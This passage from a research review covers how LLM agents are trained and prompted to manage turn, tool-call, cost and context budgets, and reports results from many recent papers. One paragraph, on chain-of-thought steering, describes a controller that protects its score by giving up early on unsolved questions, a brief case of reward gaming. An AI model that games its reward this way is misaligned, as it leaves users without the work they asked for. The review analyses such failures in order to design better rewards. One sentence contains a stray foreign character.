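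Small differences in this ranking are unreliable because most results come from a single training run per reward and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the Linear-Mag run twice on AppWorld steps with the 9B model, success within budget varied by about ten points at intermediate budgets. Sigmoid-Gate varied by only a few points and stayed broadly ahead, but the 0.4-point difference between Dual and Gate could easily be due to chance.

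An agent on a tight budget still gives up some useful work along with the waste. When Lamb and colleagues counted late successes too, agents that used more resources generally solved more tasks.

### How far the learned behaviour carries

Tests at other budgets make it less likely that the agents learned a separate routine for each of the six training budgets. The 9B step agents trained on budgets from 10 to 29, and Lamb and colleagues tested them at thirteen values from 4 to 36. The better agents kept their advantage at the new values, between the training budgets and outside their range. The same was true for API calls, but the token tests only covered budgets within the training range.

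AppWorld's "test-challenge" set has 417 harder tasks, some with apps that the agents had never seen. On these tasks, the budget-trained agents again generally did better than the untrained and success-only agents on both success within budget and compliance. The 9B agents also kept gaining from extra steps beyond 29.

The more distant test was ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark with 3,116 scenarios involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. Without any retraining, the agents solved more tasks as the budget grew, until their success rate levelled off. ASTRA's budgets ran from 2 to 14 steps, and most were tighter than any in training. But Lamb and colleagues had rebuilt ASTRA's interface to match AppWorld's, with the same kind of Python code and nearly the same instructions, so an agent that had learned to put several calls in one block could do the same in ASTRA.

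In one BabyAI episode, a 9B agent with a budget of seven turns estimated that it would need at most five, sent a seven-move trip as a single turn, and finished in four. The agent seems to have rationed in the full sense, weighing its need against its budget. But this is a selected example, and BabyAI's prompt also recommends combining moves. Lamb and colleagues never removed that advice or the running count of the remaining budget, so their results reflect the combined effect of the prompt and the training.

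No agent in the study managed two resources at once or switched from one to another. Both models are small and come from the same family, and all the environments are simulated. Compliance never became perfect, and Lamb and colleagues say a strict budget still needs a cut-off.

### Success-only training under a fixed limit

The success-only agent in this experiment could ignore its budget. Most agents trained on success do face a limit that ends the episode, but the limit is the same in every episode. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained smaller models from the earlier Qwen3 series this way. The agent saw how many turns remained and received no reward if it ran out. After training, they tested the agent with a lower limit.

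The experiments used four kinds of task: FrozenLake, a gridworld; DeepCoder-MT, where the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it; BFCL, a test of tool use; and InterCode-SQL, which involves database queries. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts. The "varied" agent trained with limits of different lengths.

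| Task (full limit in turns) | Quarter of the limit: untrained / fixed / varied | Full limit: untrained / fixed / varied |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 / 28.7 / 37.6 | 61.6 / 72.4 / 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 / 29.2 / 38.1 | 48.3 / 59.0 / 61.2 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 / 2.5 / 8.5 | 26.4 / 30.2 / 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 / 23.1 / 28.9 | 33.5 / 46.0 / 47.5 |

The fixed-limit agent beat the untrained model on every task when it had the full limit. At a quarter of the limit, it lost the whole advantage and scored nearly five points below the untrained model on DeepCoder-MT. The programming tasks were still possible under the tighter limit, since a complete solution can fit in any single turn, and the prompt stated the smaller limit. Agents trained with two other algorithms kept an advantage over the untrained 4B model on FrozenLake at a quarter of the limit, but not on DeepCoder-MT.

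Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to single moves by putting the trained and untrained models in identical positions partway through a task and comparing their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of positions on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. When they planted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole episodes went up while the quality of individual submissions went down. The agent had become better at recovering from errors but slightly worse at avoiding them, and a poor early submission does little harm when ten are available.

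The size of a fixed step limit affects how many steps a web agent learns to use. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on websites by having it imitate its own successful attempts. The paper's description of what the model received at each step includes no step counter. With a limit of 10 steps, the agent used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. With a limit of 30, its episodes quickly grew longer and it began exploring aimlessly. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, the model solved 55.8% of tasks before this training, 59.1% after training with the 10-step limit, and 45.2% after training with the 30-step limit.

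Part of the reason is probably that a limit of 30 allows long, wasteful successes, which the agent then learns to copy. In an earlier trial with a limit of 20, Shen and colleagues saw the agent treat going back and clicking random links as good moves in themselves.

But an agent trained under a short limit can learn to be brief even when steps aren't scarce. In the same trial, an agent trained with only 5 steps often stopped too early when it later had 30. A limit that grew from 10 to 30 steps during training worked best, raising the WebVoyager score to 64.8%. Episodes became shorter at first, then longer as the limit rose. The agent also wrote less reasoning per step as it took more steps, though the reward did not take token use into account.

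Other teams have also found it risky to start with a generous limit. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, increase the number of turns in stages and report that this makes training less prone to collapse. *Long-MDR* raises the limit gradually to 75 tool calls, because agents given the full allowance from the start go wrong in early attempts and then keep taking poor actions for a long time. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the limit automatically, because results on AppWorld and BFCL stop improving beyond a point that depends on the task. In all three, the designer rations the agent's resources by choosing the limit.

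How much of a given limit an agent uses also depends on the training method. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared search agents that were each allowed 32 turns. Those trained with Search-R1 and IGPO averaged about eight searches, and those trained with GiGPO and Tree-GRPO averaged about four. None came near the limit. When the limit fell below eight turns, the agents that averaged eight searches did noticeably worse, while the others held fairly steady because they already needed fewer searches.

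For the same reason, a fall in average spending is weak evidence of rationing. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, its search agent's average number of tool calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1, while its average score on four benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 51.3. The agent became more efficient, but these averages don't show whether it would search differently with 20 calls left than with 80.

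### Changing only the limit

Zhu and colleagues then changed only the turn limit. Their method, BudgetMix, draws a new limit for each group of attempts, from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns in steps of 10%. It still rewards success, and an agent that runs out of turns still earns zero.

At a quarter of the full limit, the BudgetMix agent ("varied" in the table above) beat both the untrained model and the fixed-limit agent on all four tasks. Averaged over two model sizes and three training algorithms, it scored higher than the fixed-limit agent by 7.5 points at a quarter of the limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. At the full limit, the two scored about the same. The decline in the quality of single moves also largely disappeared.

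This is strong evidence that a fixed limit, rather than the lack of a penalty term, constrained the agent's performance. It is weaker evidence of rationing, because an agent that had only learned to make better early moves would also gain most when turns were scarce. Changing only the stated limit would distinguish the two explanations.

The resource-use figures from Lamb and colleagues partly fill that gap. Gate, like BudgetMix, rewards a success only if it comes within a varying limit, and the 9B agent trained with Gate made more calls per step when its stated budget was smaller. An outcome reward can therefore teach an agent to adapt its resource use to its budget, at least when the agent can see the budget and a late success gets no reward.

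## What do budget-aware methods add?

The Gate and BudgetMix agents had to work out for themselves how to use a varying budget. Most methods that researchers call "budget-aware" give the agent more help. Some put a counter and advice in its prompt, and some run it inside a program that steers or blocks its use of the budget. Others change the training reward to favor fewer calls or less text. Any of these can raise success within budget, so a good score doesn't show whether the rationing happens in the prompt, the surrounding program or the model.

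### A counter with instructions

Budget Tracker, the module from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that lists used and remaining calls, works entirely through the prompt. It was designed for agents that answer questions with two tools, one for web searches and one for opening pages, each with its own allowance. Besides the counter, the prompt contains a spending plan:

| Share of budget left | Searches per round | Pages per round | Aim |
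|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 | up to 2 or 3 | explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | at most 1 | check one fact or answer |
| Under 10% | one search or page in total, only if essential | (same) | answer, or admit there is no answer |

The designers wrote the rationing rule here, and the model only has to follow it.

The main test used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web searching to answer. The comparison agent ran the same loop of reasoning and tool calls without the tracker. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

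| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

A larger budget did little for the agent without a tracker because the agent usually stopped before reaching its limit. When the limit rose from 30 searches to 100, it made only half a search more on average. With a limit of 50, it ran out of searches on just 0.8% of questions. On the rest, it stopped earlier because it had a plausible answer or thought it was stuck.

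The tracker's advantage depends on the baseline. With 10 calls per tool, the agent with the tracker matched the accuracy of the untracked agent with 100, at 31% lower cost. Compared with the untracked agent at the same 10-call limit, it cost 31% more and was 2.5 points more accurate. So at this limit, the tracker made the agent use more of its allowance, and the agent opened nearly twice as many pages. With 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by one to two points for each of three models.

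A customer-service test gives better evidence of rationing. It used 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to settle the request. With a tracker, Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer calls when the limit was tighter. It averaged 5.38 calls when allowed 10, 6.66 when allowed 30 and 6.82 when allowed 50, with success rates of 55.5%, 61.4% and 63.2%. Without the tracker, it made more calls at the limit of 10 (an average of 6.29) and succeeded less often (47.8%), and its results at limits of 30 and 50 were identical.

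The gain was largest in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the share of issues that Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved from 36.8% to 55.4%. The agent averaged about 46 calls both with and without the tracker, so many of the untracked runs must have been at or near the limit. The tracker probably helped the agent submit its patch in time. At a limit of 70 calls, the gain shrank to seven percentage points.

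These comparisons introduce the counter and the spending plan together, so the results don't show whether the agents benefited from seeing the counter or from being given the plan.

### Restarting until the budget is gone

The same paper describes BATS, a larger system built around the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, such as a person's profession, which help to find candidate answers, and narrow ones, which help to check them. It starts with the broad clues and keeps a checklist of what it has tried and how much of the budget each step used.

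When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model check it against every clue and consider the remaining budget. The model then accepts the answer, continues on the same path, or abandons the path and tries another. After an acceptance or a change of path, the program briefly summarizes the attempt and starts a new one with the remaining calls. The loop ends when either tool's allowance runs out, and a judge model picks the best of the accepted answers.

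With 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly double the plain agent's 12.6%. But it made 87.3 searches per question and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the plain agent. A fairer comparison is with majority voting, which uses the same budget for independent attempts and takes the most common answer. BATS scored higher than majority voting at every budget in a test on 200 of the questions.

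A version that stops at its first accepted answer scored 18.7%. Its score fell to 15.4% without the checking step and to 14.6% with neither planning nor checking. On a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, the early-stopping version scored above 37% at about $0.23 per question, while majority voting cost more than $0.50 per question for a similar score. The early-stopping version's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 29.8% with 3 calls per tool to 37.4% with 200, while the plain agent's accuracy never exceeded 30.7%.

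In full BATS, the outer loop ensures that the budget gets used. The model still makes some rationing decisions, since its choice to continue or change course depends partly on the remaining budget. However, the program determines when it makes those decisions, and the prompt provides the criteria.

BATS also needs a capable model. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters. BATS answered an average of 22.7% of questions across seven benchmarks, while another untrained search agent answered 26.6% under the same limit.

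### A search that narrows as resources run down

In BATS, the model reads the budget and decides how to respond. The Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT) from *Spend Less, Reason Better* uses a formula to make that decision instead. It treats an investigation as a tree that starts from the question, where each node is a partly finished line of enquiry. At every step, the program picks a node, the model proposes the next action from that node, and a tool returns a result.

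The same model then scores how much the step added, and the program adds this score to the previous node's value to get the new node's value. Scoring the change is meant to curb the model's tendency to overrate its own work. If the step added nothing, the program prompts the model to try a different approach. If it helped, the program prompts the model to take the same approach further, or to write an answer once the value passes a threshold.

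The budget enters when the program picks the next node. Let r be the share of the tool budget left or the share of the token budget left, whichever is smaller. Each node's chance of selection is proportional to

value^(1/r)

Suppose there are two nodes and one has twice the value of the other.

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of picking the better node |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
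| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

The search therefore begins by exploring and ends by pursuing its best lead almost exclusively. The program normally keeps searching until the budget is gone, even after it finds an answer. If the tool calls run out before any line of enquiry has produced an answer, the program makes the model answer from what the most promising one has found so far.

BAVT's tests again compared it with majority voting, this time on four sets of questions that require linking several facts. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, voting got 19.4% of answers exactly right with 5 tool calls and 33.4% with 20. BAVT got 33.8% with 5. With a Qwen3 model, voting improved only from 28.9% with 5 calls to 29.3% with 20, while BAVT reached 38.6% with 5. The Qwen3 model tended to repeat the same mistakes across attempts.

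An experiment with GPT-OSS-20B and 10 calls shows how much each part contributes:

| Version | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 26.8% |
| Tree with random choice of node | 21.5% |
| Tree with the critic's values | 30.9% |
| Tree with values and the budget exponent | 38.8% |

The exponent added eight points, a large effect for a formula that uses no information about the task. But without it, the program picks nodes in proportion to their values, which favors the best ones only weakly. Some of the gain may therefore come from searching more greedily throughout. A comparison with a fixed, higher exponent would show how much of the gain depends on timing.

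The formula also uses only the fraction of the allowance left. One call left out of five and four left out of twenty give the same exponent, although four calls may be enough to follow up a new idea and one probably isn't. The plan that the model writes at the start includes an estimate of how many calls it will need, but the formula doesn't use that estimate.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* also proves that BAVT will reach an answer if the budget is large enough. Suppose some path leads to the threshold in K productive steps, and that the program always has at least a probability p of picking the next node on it. To reach the threshold with probability 1 − ε, it is then enough to expand this many nodes:

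(1 ÷ p) × (K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε))

For K = 3, p = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee requires 67 expansions. The tests allowed at most 20 tool calls, so it has little bearing on the budgets at which BAVT did well. The guarantee is also only that the critic's score will pass the threshold, which can happen with a wrong answer.

### Forecasting the bill

When tools have different prices, an agent can use up its budget with one purchase. INTENT, the method in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, checks each paid call before the agent makes it. A second model reveals the agent's plan by simulating the rest of the episode, assuming that every tool returns the result the agent is seeking. Another predictor estimates the chance that each call in the plan will return that result.

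If a call costs c and works with probability ρ, an agent that retries until it succeeds will pay c ÷ ρ on average. Suppose the agent has $30 left and plans two purchases, one at $8 with an 80% chance of success and one at $12 with a 50% chance. The expected total is $10 + $24 = $34, so INTENT blocks the first purchase even though the agent could afford it. INTENT then shows the agent the simulated plan and the odds, and the agent proposes something else. INTENT also multiplies the estimate by a risk setting. At 0.8, the same plan would count as $27.20 and go ahead.

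The test used 765 tasks, each with about 20 tools to choose from. Every task had a budget of 50, and each tool had a random price between 5 and 50. The table gives the percentage of episodes that stayed within budget, followed by the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5 / 19.1 | 24.7 / 18.1 |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2 / 30.9 | 87.6 / 48.5 |
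| Search that cuts off unaffordable branches | 100 / 44.9 | 100 / 57.2 |
| BATS | 100 / 53.0 | 100 / 52.8 |
| INTENT | 100 / 63.8 | 100 / 76.0 |

The second row shows how the models behave on their own when given the prices. Both complied far more often, so both responded to the budget, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent in a third of its episodes, often by retrying calls that had failed. The perfect compliance in the lower rows comes from a program that blocks overspending. Blocking alone doesn't explain INTENT's lead, though, because the other two blocking methods in the table solved far fewer tasks.

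INTENT saves money on tools by using more computation. It used 1.7 times as many tokens as the unaided agent with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano, and none of those tokens counted against the budget. Another limitation is that prices were random, so they carried no information about quality. In a real market, a more expensive data source is often better, and an agent has to judge whether the improvement is worth the money.

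INTENT's designers decided against training the agent. They argue that tools and prices change after training, and that an agent can't tell from a tool's description that the service behind it has become unreliable. This is a good argument against teaching a model the value of particular tools, but a weaker one against teaching it to respond to a budget given in its context, since the agents Lamb and colleagues trained could handle budgets they had never seen.

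*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) lets the agent decide when to use resources but gives it better information. Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points and looking something up deducts 5. An agent that is 98% sure can gain at most 2 points by looking, so it should answer at once, while one that is 70% sure can gain up to 30 and should look. Because the agent may not know this probability, the method estimates it separately, either from the model's own confidence or with a trained predictor. It then gives the estimate to the model and asks it to weigh the next step against the resources that step would use. Agents given the estimate balanced performance and resource use better than agents that relied on prompting or reinforcement learning without it, which made poor trade-offs even in simple settings. This suggests that some wasteful agents understand the trade-off but misjudge how much they still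 need to find out.

### Rewarding fewer calls

A training reward can also push the model itself to save resources. But if the reward directly favors saving, an agent that saves shows only that this reward worked. It is not evidence that the agent would have learned to save from a reward for success alone.

Hongru Wang and colleagues introduced an influential example, OTC, in the 2025 paper "Acting less is reasoning more!". *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes OTC's reward as combining the correctness of the answer with the efficiency of the tool calls. The standard for efficiency is the fewest calls in any correct attempt from the same group. If three attempts at a question succeed with two, three and six calls, the target is two.

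*CARE-PO* (2026) objects that this target changes with the agent's behavior. If every correct attempt uses six calls, six counts as efficient even if the question needed only one, and the target drops to one only once the agent finds a one-call solution. Efficiency rewards can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. If the penalty for calls cancels the reward for a correct answer, a slow success and a quick failure get the same score, so group-relative training doesn't favor the success.

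Papers disagree about whether OTC lowers accuracy. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) says that OTC removes redundant calls without making answers worse. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that OTC reduced accuracy by up to 14.2%. In the same comparison, AdaTIR's method cut tool calls by 44.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems and raised accuracy by 6.6 points over an agent trained without an efficiency reward. These results come from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper is inconsistent about whether OTC was allowed one call per problem or three. With a single call, the agent has little to ration because it can only decide whether to use the tool.

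Cutting tool calls across the board does the most damage on tasks where the calls matter most. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a small Qwen3 model lost 2.5 times as much accuracy per saved call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking models to reason before each decision helped on easy tasks, but they still skipped calls they needed on hard ones. The same request reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9% because the model wrote about calls it was going to make but never made them.

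OTC does not tell the agent how many tool calls it may make, so the agent learns to be equally sparing with them whatever the budget. A user who allows twenty searches gets the same agent as a user who allows two. Sun and colleagues criticise OTC for this.

### Stated lengths and effort levels

The first methods that taught a model to follow a stated limit worked on single answers. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), used reinforcement learning to control how long a reasoning model thinks. *CARE-PO* groups it with methods that adjust the model's internal reasoning but not its tool calls.

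*BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer within a given number of tokens. Its reward combines correctness with a penalty for missing the target length, and the penalty is much larger for answers that are too long than for those that are too short. Training starts with generous budgets, tightens them in stages, and ends with a mix of all the earlier budgets so that the model keeps its ability to use the larger ones. This is meant to produce a model that can obey any of several limits. Shen and colleagues, who wanted a web agent that could eventually use a long episode well, got better results by increasing the step limit during training.

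*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that guides a reasoning model and can end its work. If the reward only penalises exceeding the budget, the controller can protect its score by giving up early on questions it hasn't solved, a problem that also affects agents. The paper therefore也penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. A correct answer scores 1, falling towards 1 − α the further the controller exceeds the budget. A wrong answer scores 0, falling towards −α if the controller either exceeds the budget or stops with much of it left. Missing the budget by up to 10% carries no penalty.

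Some models let the user ask for more or less effort without naming a limit. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, accuracy and output length both increase steadily as the user raises the effort setting, on agent tasks as well as reasoning problems. This goes further than OTC, which makes a model uniformly frugal, because the model adapts to a signal. But the setting stays the same throughout an episode, so the model can't learn from it how much is left, as it can from the countdown in Anthropic's task budgets.

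### One agent for many budgets

Sun and colleagues trained search agents to manage their search budgets themselves. Their method, AnySearch, produces one model that should work with any stated number of searches and without a running counter. The method gives the model help during training and then removes it.

For the first 100 of 500 training steps, the agent sees how many searches it has used and how many remain before every decision. The prompt tells it to assess whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. The budget starts at five searches and falls by one every 20 training steps. For the remaining 400 steps, the counter and the advice are removed, and the agent is told only its total budget, at the start of each episode. The training program now draws the budget at random, but favours budget sizes with which the agent performs poorly. About 30% of these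 episodes allow one search and about 12% allow five.

The reward gives 0.5 for a correct answer and 0.15 for the right format, with a small deduction for very long output. A correct answer also earns a bonus for economy:

bonus = 0.3 × (share of the group that is correct) × (share of the budget unspent) × (rank among correct attempts)

The rank is 1 for the correct attempt with the fewest searches and 0 for the one with the most, with the others in between. Suppose the agent makes five attempts at a question with a budget of five, and three are correct:

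| Attempt | Searches | Budget unspent | Rank | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.794 |
| Correct | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.704 |
| Correct | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.650 |
| Wrong | 2 | – | – | 0 | 0.150 |
| Wrong | 5 | – | – | 0 | 0.150 |

A wrong answer gets no bonus however quick it is, so an agent can't earn the bonus by giving up early. The bonus also shrinks when fewer attempts at a question succeed, which weakens the pressure to save on hard questions. Setting the bonus to full strength on every question lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 37.5% to 35.4%.

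With five searches allowed, the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent answered 43.1% of questions correctly across the seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best rival trained agent. Removing the help partway through training mattered. Agents that kept it throughout training did noticeably worse when they lost it in the test, especially on small budgets, and agents that never had it did worst. Restoring the counter for the finished AnySearch agent made almost no difference.

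Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent has internalised budget tracking. The result shows that the agent can work without a counter, but the counting is easy because there are at most eight searches and each one is visible in the agent's own transcript.

Sun and colleagues also tested budgets of six to eight searches, larger than any in training, and accuracy kept rising. On one benchmark of 125 questions, it rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, a gain of two or three correct answers.

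The agent's average number of searches raises a bigger doubt about whether it adapts to larger budgets. Sun and colleagues report accuracy and correct answers per search. Dividing the first by the second gives an average of 1.1 to 1.3 searches per question for every model and benchmark at budgets of four, five and six. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the average was slightly lower with a budget of six than with four. In one published example, the agent uses four of its six searches to check a date carefully, but such cases must be rare if the average is so low. Budgets of one or two searches would constrain the agent, and it does well there. With larger budgets, it behaves much more like an agent that has learned to search sparingly than one that searches in proportion to its budget.

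Sun and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to showing what an agent would learn from being rewarded for success alone. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with the same varying budgets and temporary help as the full version, but without the bonus for economy. With five searches allowed, this agent made about 1.5 searches per question, while the full version made 1.1 or 1.2 (two published tables differ). The full version was also 2.7 points more accurate. It correctly answered 417 questions that the other agent got wrong and missed 77 that the other got right. It had stopped with searches left in only 41 of those 77.

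The bonus made the agent search less without making it give up too soon. The experiment can't show that an agent rewarded for success alone fails to ration, because an agent that averages 1.5 searches rarely runs out when it is allowed five. Testing that would require comparing the two agents on questions that need several searches, with budgets small enough that the agent has to choose which searches to make.

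## Do agents learn to manage their own context window?

Unlike turns or time, context space can be freed during a task. An agent can summarise old text, move it to a file, or hand a subtask to a fresh context. Several teams now use reinforcement learning to train agents to do this. In most of their systems, the agent learns what to keep, while the harness controls when to compress. An agent is rationing its context only if it also decides when to compress, based on how much room it has and how much it needs.

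### What a summary gains and loses

Suppose the coding agent has filled 150,000 of its 200,000 tokens, and a test log takes up 25,000 of them. Replacing the log with a 500-token summary frees 24,500 tokens. If there is a 20% chance that the agent will need the full log again and have to rerun the tests to get it, it will use an average of 5,000 tokens restoring the log. Replacing the log is worthwhile if the remaining work needs 60,000 tokens, because only 50,000 are free. If the remaining work needs only 10,000, the agent risks having to rerun the tests to free space it won't use.

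The loss can be much larger when the agent doesn't know what it has forgotten. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having one model code on SWE-bench Verified while different models wrote its summaries. The coding model solved 49.0% of issues with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best. It also needed slightly fewer summaries per issue with the best summariser (1.01 against 1.13), possibly because it repeated less work.

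Archiving avoids some of this loss. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, prove a limit on what an agent can do without an archive. A history consists of N unrelated blocks of k bits each, and the prompt has room for only B bits. After the agent has compressed the history, it learns which block it must reproduce exactly. Its chance of success is then at most

B ÷ (Nk) + 1/k

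If the prompt can hold a fifth of the history and the blocks are long, an agent that relies on the prompt alone can succeed about 20% of the time. An agent that stores the blocks in files and keeps a short pointer to each can always succeed, as long as the pointers and one block fit in the prompt. Summaries do better than this worst case on real transcripts, which are repetitive, but the proof shows why a single exact error message is easy to lose.

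### Memories of constant size

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model read documents far too long for its context window by splitting each one into pieces of 5,000 tokens. At each step, the model sees the question, one piece and its notes, which are limited to 1,024 tokens, and writes new notes that replace the old ones. After the last piece, it answers from the notes alone. A document of 3.5 million tokens takes 700 rewrites of the notes, each within a window of about 8,000 tokens.

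The model is rewarded only for a correct answer, and every rewrite in an attempt receives the same group-relative score. If the model drops the crucial fact in its ninth rewrite, training discourages the first eight as strongly as the ninth.

This crude signal produced good results. The 14-billion-parameter version answered 80.5% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1% on documents of 3.5 million, although it had trained on documents of about 60,000. The model it started from, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fell from 75.0% at 7,000 tokens to 2.3% at 896,000. But that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of reading in pieces.

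*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that search and shop online. The agent begins each turn by writing an "internal state", which combines its reasoning with the information it keeps for later turns. It then searches or answers. Once the agent has written the next state, the harness deletes the previous turn. The question-answering agent earns reward for exactly correct answers, but not for using less memory.

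Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the agent learns to manage memory without a reward for efficiency. The agent does learn what to keep without one, because it can't later use a fact it failed to carry forward. But memory use stays nearly constant mostly because the harness deletes old turns, which it would also do for an untrained agent. The agent affects the amount of memory used only through the length of each new state.

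On tasks that combine 16 questions, MEM1's 7-billion-parameter agent scored 3.5 times as high as the untrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used 3.7 times less memory. *ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made a harder comparison, between the released MEM1 agent and an untrained agent of the same size that summarised its history whenever an 8,000-token window was full. The question scores below are totals across all the questions in a task, so the maximum is 16 or 32. BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents.

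| Agent | 16 questions | 32 questions | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, summarises when full | 2.38 | 0.57 | 7.8% |
| MEM1 | 2.39 | 1.21 | 3.5% |

MEM1's trained memory helped on the longest chains of questions, which resemble its training tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, it did worse than the untrained summaries.

### Folding a subtask away

Context-Folding lets the agent choose when to save space. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent two extra tools. The agent uses "branch" to open a side thread for a subtask, such as finding the function that reads a folder. The side thread starts with everything in the main thread, and the agent searches and reads there. It then uses "return" to go back to the main thread with a short message about the outcome, and the harness removes the rest of the side thread. The window holds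 32,768 tokens, but with up to ten branches the agent can process about ten times as much text.

Sun, Lu and colleagues found that a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure didn't teach this well. Agents read long files in the main thread until they ran out of room, or opened a branch and then did the rest of the task there. The full method, FoldGRPO, therefore adds three penalties, Q:

- −1 for all text the agent writes in the main thread once that thread fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch;
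- −0.2 for a branch in which the agent strays from its subtask, as judged by a small OpenAI model;
- −1 for a turn with a failed tool call.

Each token's score depends on the attempt's reward R and on any penalty that applies to the token:

score = (R + Q, kept between 0 and 1, − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of eight attempts succeed, an ordinary token in a successful attempt scores +1. In the same attempt, a token in an overfull main thread scores −1, as if the attempt had failed, and a token in a straying branch scores +0.6. The penalties only change what the agent learns from successful attempts. Tokens in failed attempts score −1 with or without a penalty, because the sum of reward and penalty can't go below 0.

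These are the percentages of tasks solved, all with the same 36-billion-parameter model and the same window:

| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises when full, untrained | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Summarises when full, trained on success only | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folds, untrained | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Folds, trained on success only | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folds, trained with the penalties | 62.0 | 58.0 |

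Most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. When both agents trained on success only, the folding agent answered six more of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly than the summarising agent, a difference of four points. The penalties added another eight correct answers. A single test of this size is too small to be sure of either difference.

The agents' use of the window changed much more. On BrowseComp-Plus, success-only training nearly doubled the average length of the main thread, from 12,195 to 22,285 tokens. The share of tasks that the agent finished within its context limit fell from 80.6% to 73.8%. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to 7,752 tokens and the agent finished 93.5% of tasks. (SWE-bench Verified showed a similar fall in the finish rate under success-only training, but the published main-thread lengths there, about 48,000 tokens, exceed the stated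 window and are hard to interpret.)

This is some of the most direct evidence against relying on the outcome reward alone. The agent had a context limit and a way to stay within it, and it failed some tasks because it ran out of room. Training still improved its answers but made it worse at managing its context. The run lasted only 50 training steps, so the outcome reward might have corrected this in a longer run.

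The penalised agent chooses when to fold, but it may not base that choice on how much room is left in its context window. Its main thread averaged less than half the length at which the penalty begins, as expected if it had learned to do all its heavy reading in branches even when its window is mostly empty. It does respond to the size of the task. When Sun, Lu and colleagues combined 50 questions into one and removed the limit on branches, the agent opened an average of 32.6, although it had never needed more than ten in training.

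### Summaries at a fixed trigger

Commercial developers have so far described a simpler arrangement. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. When the conversation reaches a set length, the harness inserts a request to summarise it. Composer reasons about what to keep, writes a summary and continues from there, with a record of its plan, its remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so training makes summaries that led to success more likely and those that lost important information less likely.

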